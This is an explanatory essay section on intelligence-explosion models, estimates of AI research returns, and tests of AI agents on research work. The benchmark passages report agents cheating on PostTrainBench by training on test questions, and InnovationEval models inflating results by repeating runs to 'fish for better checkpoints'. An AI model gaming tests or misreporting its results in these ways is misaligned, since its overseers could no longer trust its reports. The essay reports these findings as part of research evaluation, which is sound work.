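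Slow adoption offers little protection against harm. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can break the chain. If both are right, the first sudden effects of scientific AI could be harmful.

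### Ways around slow experiments

People who expect fast progress reply that the slow steps in research can become fewer and faster. In the 100-week project, if better theory halved the number of experiments that had to be done in sequence and robots halved the time each one took, the wait would fall from 30 weeks to 7.5. If desk work took no time, the project would then run 13 times as fast, compared with the original ceiling of 3.3. Economists would call this a higher elasticity in the long run than in the short run, and Amodei expects the same when he writes that intelligence will increasingly get around the other limits.

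Better theory helps scientists get more from existing data and rule out experiments they would learn little from. In a modest example from 2026, Schwartz and colleagues' AI workflow extended published economics articles, starting from existing data. But reanalysis has limits. The particle physicists in Amodei's list still need a bigger accelerator, and the growing backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that AI has so far created more demand for experiments than it has removed.

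Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold already does this for many protein structures, though Benjamin Jones points out that it has not by itself made drug design as a whole much faster. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out required animal testing for some drugs, partly in favour of computer models that predict toxicity. The plan shows that legal requirements can change, but the models still have to prove as reliable as animal tests, and developers need experimental data to build and check them.

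Robotic laboratories have the clearest results. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and found one that cut the cost of production by 40%. The system needed only six rounds of experiments because the robots could test thousands of mixtures at a time.

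That task suited robots unusually well because the reactions were quick, small and nearly identical. Robots can run a thousand such reactions at once, but they cannot shorten an experiment that has to wait for a mouse to age. The ceiling on how much AI can speed up research is therefore likely to rise first in chemistry, materials science and work on isolated molecules, and last in fields that depend on whole animals or on people.

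## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

AI research experiments run on computers and need no cells, mice or patients. A company that has built a better AI system can use it to develop the next one almost immediately. No other science has such a direct feedback loop. A better cancer drug does not make anyone better at cancer research, and a better chip design helps only after somebody has manufactured the chips, which can take years.

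The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought that repeating this process would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". People now use the term for AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

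*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's conclusion does not follow, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount until progress stalls. Economists therefore ask whether better AI adds research effort faster than new discoveries get harder to make.

### The standard model

Most of this work concerns software progress, which means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield better or cheaper AI from the same hardware. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. The usual model is:

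growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 24%. To keep the growth rate constant, the company needs 59% more researchers after every doubling.

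Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the compute that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour therefore grows in proportion to *S*, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

Growth accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*. Economists usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *a*/*b* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They call *r* the returns to research effort.

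In the example, *r* is 1.5. Each doubling of *S* raises the growth rate by about 15%, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15, and ten doublings quadruple it. If the two exponents were swapped, *r* would be 0.67 and ten doublings would cut the growth rate to a quarter.

Better software translates directly into more labour only when it makes AI cheaper to run, so that the company can run more copies. If it makes AI cheaper to train, the company may get a more capable system instead. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

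### Estimates of the returns to research

Discoveries get harder to make in most fields. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the regular doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This increase is not in itself evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the same figures give a high *r*. Research effort doubled just over four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort brought nearly five doublings of density.

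The study's figures imply an *r* of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. The study also counts spending on equipment as research effort, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* would be lower if labour alone grew.

AI software seems to lie between these two cases. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared efficiency gains with the number of people publishing papers in three areas of AI, and its central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. An earlier study of computer chess, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), gave 0.83. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) settled on 1.2 after adjusting an estimate of *r* for computer vision (software that recognises images).

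| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

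Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Their range for the third area is the widest of the three, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Davidson and Houlden's adjustments show how much these numbers depend on judgement. They started from 1.4 and doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They raised it again to 4 to allow for improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because a company with fixed hardware cannot keep running more experiments, and to 1.7 because its researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between the final estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

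Hardware growth is a particular problem for all the estimates. Some of the apparent software progress may have been possible only because companies had more chips each year. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on scale, leaving only about 2.6-fold from the rest. Measured against recent growth in the staff of AI companies, that smaller gain would imply an *r* of about 0.1.

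This is probably too pessimistic, because a company with fixed hardware would already have a lot of it and could look for methods that work well at that scale. But it would not get the new possibilities that each larger generation of hardware has opened up.

### How fast and how far

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Across the three areas, *a* averages 1.40 and *b* averages 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

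They give this result for fully automated research, assuming that *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. The result also depends on an unusually high value of *a*. With an exponent of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they hindered one another. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, so two cases with similar values of *r* can accelerate at quite different rates. The table applies the same calculation to other exponents.

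| *a* | *b* | *r* | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | +31% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | +21% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | +15% | 31 months |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −13% | Never |

These calculations start from today's pace, but a company that automated its research might go from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions. Davidson and Houlden include this initial boost by imagining a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple version of their model, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by a further 5.5, making it about 15 times as fast. That is far less than the 900-fold increase in labour, because the copies duplicate some work and share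 the same computers for experiments. After comparing this result with surveys of AI researchers, they chose a median initial speed-up of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. They doubt that progress could average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a radically new type of AI.

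Most of the three years comes from the initial boost. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year of software progress at eight times the recent pace equals four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. The feedback adds less because *r* falls as software approaches a ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that ceiling, measured in doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

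Nobody knows how efficient AI software could become. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation it could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient, based partly on a comparison with the human brain. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28, so AI could become 10,000 times as efficient just by learning as efficiently as people do. They think AI could then become more efficient than people, who live too briefly to learn all that their brains could hold and spend much of their time on things other than their work.

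### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers think of ways to improve an AI system and then test them by training experimental models. If better thinking cannot replace those tests, a fixed stock of chips will limit progress however many AI researchers run on it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution), using the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

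"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and two versions of its model give opposite results. The first measures experiments by the raw amount of compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces compute. The second measures experiments by the number of near-frontier training runs that the compute allows and gives an elasticity of about zero, which means that labour cannot replace those runs at all.

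An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. This is a large response to the price change, so compute and labour look like good substitutes. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold. Each researcher can then run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any of these more expensive experiments with labour, so experiments and labour look impossible to substitute.

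Neither result is reliable. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most of the companies' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This nearly assumes the second result, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. For the first result, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

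If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour can keep raising research effort on the same chips, and whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on *r*. If it is below 1, research effort on those chips has a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

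More efficient algorithms may not raise that ceiling. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company build a better frontier model with the same chips, and researchers then need to know what works on the better model. They can avoid this problem if they learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If they could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. AI developers already make some predictions like this, but Chan and colleagues say that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. An explosion would therefore require AI to keep getting better at such predictions, or to find improvements that need little testing.

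### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research, but for some time people will still do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives two conditions for an explosion in that case. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. The cost of running AI also has to fall fast enough, because otherwise a company has to spread the same chips ever more thinly across the tasks that AI takes over.

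Each condition has its own version of *r*. The central estimate is 1.07 for the cost of running AI (see the table of estimates) and 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22 for the latter. The estimate for taking over tasks combines METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, with data on how research work divides into short and long tasks. On these data, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

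Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from the ranges in the literature. This is not the probability of an explosion, according to the paper. The uncertainty is mostly about how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where this rate was in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. But it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which may make an explosion look harder.

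Cunningham and colleagues add that AI will probably help with some parts of AI research more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" followed by a stall. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one free but cannot improve the other, training becomes only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new types of model.

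Growth in the rest of the economy could make up for some of these weaknesses. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues discuss AI that boosts both other technologies and the production of goods and services. Their 2026 model, which Chan and colleagues summarise, covers both software and hardware research. It shows that automation can in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as both kinds of research are automated fast enough.

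Several feedback loops can together sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. In a simplified model by Cunningham and colleagues, this happens if the strengths of the separate loops total more than 1. For example, if better AI software contributes 0.6, the extra chips and data that AI's earnings pay for might contribute another 0.5, bringing the total to 1.1. The loops that run through the economy are slower, though, because they require building chip factories and power stations.

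### Training time and the end of an explosion

If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the standard model implies that software becomes infinitely good in just under three years. Each doubling takes only 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Like the infinite income in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, this result is a sign that the model eventually stops applying.

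In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives one reason why it must stop. He focuses on the "generation time", which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to develop an improved system before that system can help with research. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. Suppose the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times and the fourth sixteen times. The total improvement over the year would be enormous, a factor of 1,024, but still finite.

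Ord proves that a true mathematical explosion to infinity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly enough. Larger improvements in each generation cannot make up for a fixed delay. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely, so he expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while but not to head for infinity. He describes four phases:

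1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth may be exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Progress levels off as AI approaches some limit.

That limit may be far below perfect intelligence. It might come from silicon chips, from neural networks, or from a lack of training data about things people have never written down.

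The speed of the third phase depends on the shortest useful loop, and the largest training runs take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research nonprofit, argues that more efficient algorithms can shorten these runs as progress speeds up. The company then has to use some of its gains to shorten training instead of to improve its models. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of their model and reached broadly the same conclusions. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, although Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far this can go.

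### How close AI research is to the threshold

AI already helps with AI research, so researchers can ask how strong this feedback loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: how much extra research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's abilities, and how much those abilities add to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

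They conclude that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop therefore has roughly three fifths of the required strength, but they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger.

METR (2026), a note by two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, calls these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and there are no public figures for how much compute the companies use to run AI for research. The note says the evidence does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

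Even if the feedback loop falls short of the threshold and is too weak to sustain itself, AI can keep improving quickly, and even accelerate, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require very fast growth to last for a long time. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that every physical process eventually runs short of some resource. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought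 only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

Thorstad also examines an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that even if this is true of small differences in intelligence, it may not stay true through many generations of machines.

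Economists have included several of his objections in their models. The exponent *b* allows for ideas getting harder to find, and growth can still accelerate if *a* is larger than *b*. So far, some estimates put *a* above *b* and others put it below.

The objection about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. A program whose rating rises steadily is also improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, so its progress can correctly be called linear or exponential. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

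Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Nobody has observed AI research running with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers, and a value of *r* estimated over one decade may not hold for the next thousandfold improvement. This is a serious problem for predictions of growth through many orders of magnitude, but less of a problem for the prediction that three years of progress will happen in one, because that requires the pace to stay high for only a year.

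### Acceleration without a jump

None of these models depends on a discontinuity. Forethought says its argument relies on ordinary improvements in software that feed back into research. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling raises the growth rate by 31%, so anyone who measured the first few doublings could see the acceleration. The initial boost in Davidson and Houlden's main model looks like a jump only because the model begins on the day AI takes over all the research. They got similar results from a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually from today's level.

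The models have a threshold at *r* = 1, like the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, but crossing it changes very little at first. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.01, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only 0.7%. The chain reaction in a reactor just above its threshold can still grow out of control quickly, because each generation takes a small fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI takes weeks or months.

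People outside the company might still see jumps. If progress is ten times as fast as today and the company releases a new model every three months, each release would contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If the company keeps its best models to itself for a year, the next release could contain ten years' worth. The underlying progress would be smooth, but the public, rival companies and governments would have little chance to learn from the stages in between.

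A discontinuity in AI research would need another cause, such as a new learning method of the kind Byrnes expects or a single model that takes over many of the remaining research tasks at once.

### What an explosion would mean for other sciences

The *S* in the standard model measures AI software, so an explosion in *S* does not guarantee an explosion in physics or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might become superhuman at optimising code while improving slowly at work for which it lacks training data.

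Mathematics would probably benefit early, since computers can check proofs just as they can check code. AI now learns much of its mathematics and programming by attempting problems and finding out at once whether it succeeded. Chan and colleagues say advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Ord similarly points out that AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would never fail at the kinds of task in those tests, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

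Bensinger defines STEM-level AI as having broad scientific abilities. If AI research produced such a system and then improved it a thousandfold, every science would gain abundant AI reasoning at about the same time. This is the most direct way an intelligence explosion could make the effect on science fast as well as large.

But no other science has the same loop. A discovery in chemistry does not create more chemists unless it leads to better chips or better AI, which is rare. The explosion would give chemistry more and better AI researchers, but chemistry experiments would still limit what they could do.

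## Controlled tests of AI systems on research work

Models of an intelligence explosion start with AI that can do a human researcher's job. To find out how close current systems are, experimenters give them research tasks, score the results by criteria set in advance, and compare them with people's results. Most of these tests concern AI research, so they are weaker evidence about biology or physics.

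### Tasks with a clear score

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gave the same AI research tasks to AI agents and human experts. The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did. Real projects take weeks or months, so an agent that leads after a few hours may fall behind by the end.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger part of the job. A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers put it through a second stage of training called post-training. Rank and colleagues had AI agents do this stage by themselves. Each agent received a small model without post-training (a "base" model), one benchmark to improve it on, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

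The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. The base models reached 18.1% without any training when given a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to format their answers.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to choose the right software command 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. In competition mathematics, however, the best agent averaged 5% and the official models 29%. The official versions had the advantage of thousands of chip-hours of training, but the disadvantage of having to be good at many things.

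Agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored a few months later. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model. An AI judge checked for cheating, and Rank and colleagues gave the base model's score to any run it caught.

### An automated safety researcher

In April 2026, AI agents beat people on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are, so researchers study a small-scale version of this problem in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, which are often wrong. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

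In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

The contest was not quite equal, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one set of data. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-sized commercial model, it brought no clear improvement.

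The experiment is also evidence about how much extra copies of an AI system help. Left to themselves, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, consistent with Trammell's worry about uniform AI teams. Telling each agent to start with a different research direction removed some of this duplication, at least on this problem, and the agents made faster progress and reached a higher score.

Anthropic reported a broader follow-up in August 2026. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while those of six researchers closed 20%. However, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their proposals before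 submitting them, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run.

This time the approach also worked on a large commercial model. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap in an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The version of Opus 4.8 Anthropic released had closed 72%.

Most of the agents' methods were refinements of published ones. For example, 98% of the proposals for reducing flattery relied on the same known technique. The agents' advantage was in quickly trying variations and measuring each one. This kind of work is a large part of AI research but a much smaller part of sciences where each trial takes weeks.

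### Whether AI can make a new discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test designed by Epoch AI that agents cannot pass by refining known methods. Owen and Bye chose a recent discovery by human researchers, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper reporting that discovery, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

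Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. Sol's brought 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It also seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described some of these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human therefore has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time it saves.

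The models had trouble with more than coming up with new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably learned about the human method in training but still could not match it. Fable 5 could not match it either when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. Chan and colleagues similarly note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

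InnovationEval has so far covered only one discovery, and it sets a high standard by comparing models with a published human success. Most human attempts to improve AI training also fail. The result shows that these models could not reliably match a good paper, but it does not show that they were worse than a typical researcher with the same resources.

AI has done better at judging research ideas than at producing them. According to Chan and colleagues, models can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will work. This could matter a great deal where only a few experiments can be run. If better predictions raised the share of successful experiments from one in ten to one in five, a company could make twice as many discoveries with the same chips.

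An AI system has also completed a whole research project, from generating ideas and running experiments to writing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. Passing review shows that AI can produce a competent paper. But workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so they could easily miss the kind of selective reporting that Owen and Bye found.

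A larger but less controlled experiment had similar results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that 35 human laboratories ran for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of discovery. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

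Most of the ingredients of general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A model would have to connect these and then find the right equations. Success would be strong evidence that AI can create a fundamental theory and not just extend existing work, and it would support Bensinger's view that connecting distant fields is very valuable.

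Such a test would be hard to run fairly. Later knowledge can leak into old texts through modern introductions, notes and wrong dates. GPT-6 Astra recognised the problem in InnovationEval and rebuilt part of the published answer, which shows how much this leakage matters. The wording of the question can also give away too much. For example, asking for a theory in which matter curves space already supplies the main idea.

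A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a weak result might reflect a lack of training data. Even a clear success would be little evidence that AI could run a laboratory, since Einstein needed no new experiments to find his equations.

### Protein design

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test that included laboratory experiments. Claude had to design small proteins that attach firmly to a target protein, which is how many modern medicines work. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they attached to the target.

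Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic tried two models, and it ran one of them, Mythos Preview, in two ways.

| Set-up | Time allowed | Chip-hours allowed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

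Working on one target at a time gave the best result, but it also allowed about three times as much total computing, so the focus may not explain the whole improvement.

The typical success rate is 10% to 15%. Anthropic calculated this from a public database of designs for a different mix of targets, so the comparison is only approximate. A closer comparison is possible for a protein called RBX1, which Adaptyv Bio had used in a public competition. Of the competitors' designs, 3.7% bound to RBX1, compared with 40% of Mythos Preview's. Claude's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner.

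People did little during the test except approve requests and keep the computers running. But Claude started with about 30,000 tokens of instructions on protein design, and it used specialist programs that other researchers had built. Claude itself chose where on each target the designed proteins should attach, combined the programs, improved the designs over several rounds and selected the best. This work can take a human specialist weeks.

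The result therefore supports a modest version of the case for general AI. Narrow programs for protein design already existed, and Claude did much of the skilled work that people had needed to do to use them. Its ability was uneven, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. None of its 90 designs for one large bacterial protein clearly bound to it, and Opus 4.8 succeeded on a difficult target where the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed.

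The laboratory work still took weeks, and finding a protein that binds is only the start of developing a drug. Another example from the same report shows where AI may still save time. Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample's raw data in under 25 minutes and measured its purity at 96.4%, almost exactly the laboratory's figure. The laboratory's report had taken four days, although its staff typically spend only about two minutes processing each spectrum of this kind. Most of the possible saving was therefore in the wait for someone to get to the sample, though Anthropic tested only one.

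### Trials with skilled people

A model can do well on a test without helping the people who use it. The most direct way to measure how much it helps is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which people may use AI or which tasks people may use it for.

METR (2026) ran controlled tests with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. That August, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, covering more than 800 tasks.

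| Trial | Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten of the original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both estimates from the second trial are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

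A trial can miss a large effect if participants hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75. But if the programmer enters only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program for training AI models run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

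That is a large gain from a single change of model. But the pilot did not compare either model with working without AI, and making a program faster is the kind of easily measured task that AI does best. The result suggests that AI progress can quickly speed up parts of AI research, but it does not show how much faster a whole project would go.

### Why scores run ahead of practical value

Benchmarks have to be cheap to run and easy to score, so their designers choose well-defined tasks with definite answers. Real jobs also include deciding what the task is, finding the necessary information and judging whether the result is good. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained small.

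An automatic score can also leave out things that matter to the people who will use the work. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that many code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests would not have been accepted into the real projects. Developers may also train their models for particular benchmarks, much as schools prepare pupils for an exam.

AI's success rate also depends greatly on how good the work has to be. According to MIT Sloan, researchers at MIT collected more than 60,000 expert judgements of AI's answers to over 6,000 work tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that by late 2025, models produced minimally acceptable work on about 65% of tasks, but their success rate never passed 50% when the standard was "superior". Science depends heavily on superior work, since an adequate paper seldom changes a field.

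Epoch AI has tried to measure practical value directly by giving models its own work and grading them as it would an employee. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

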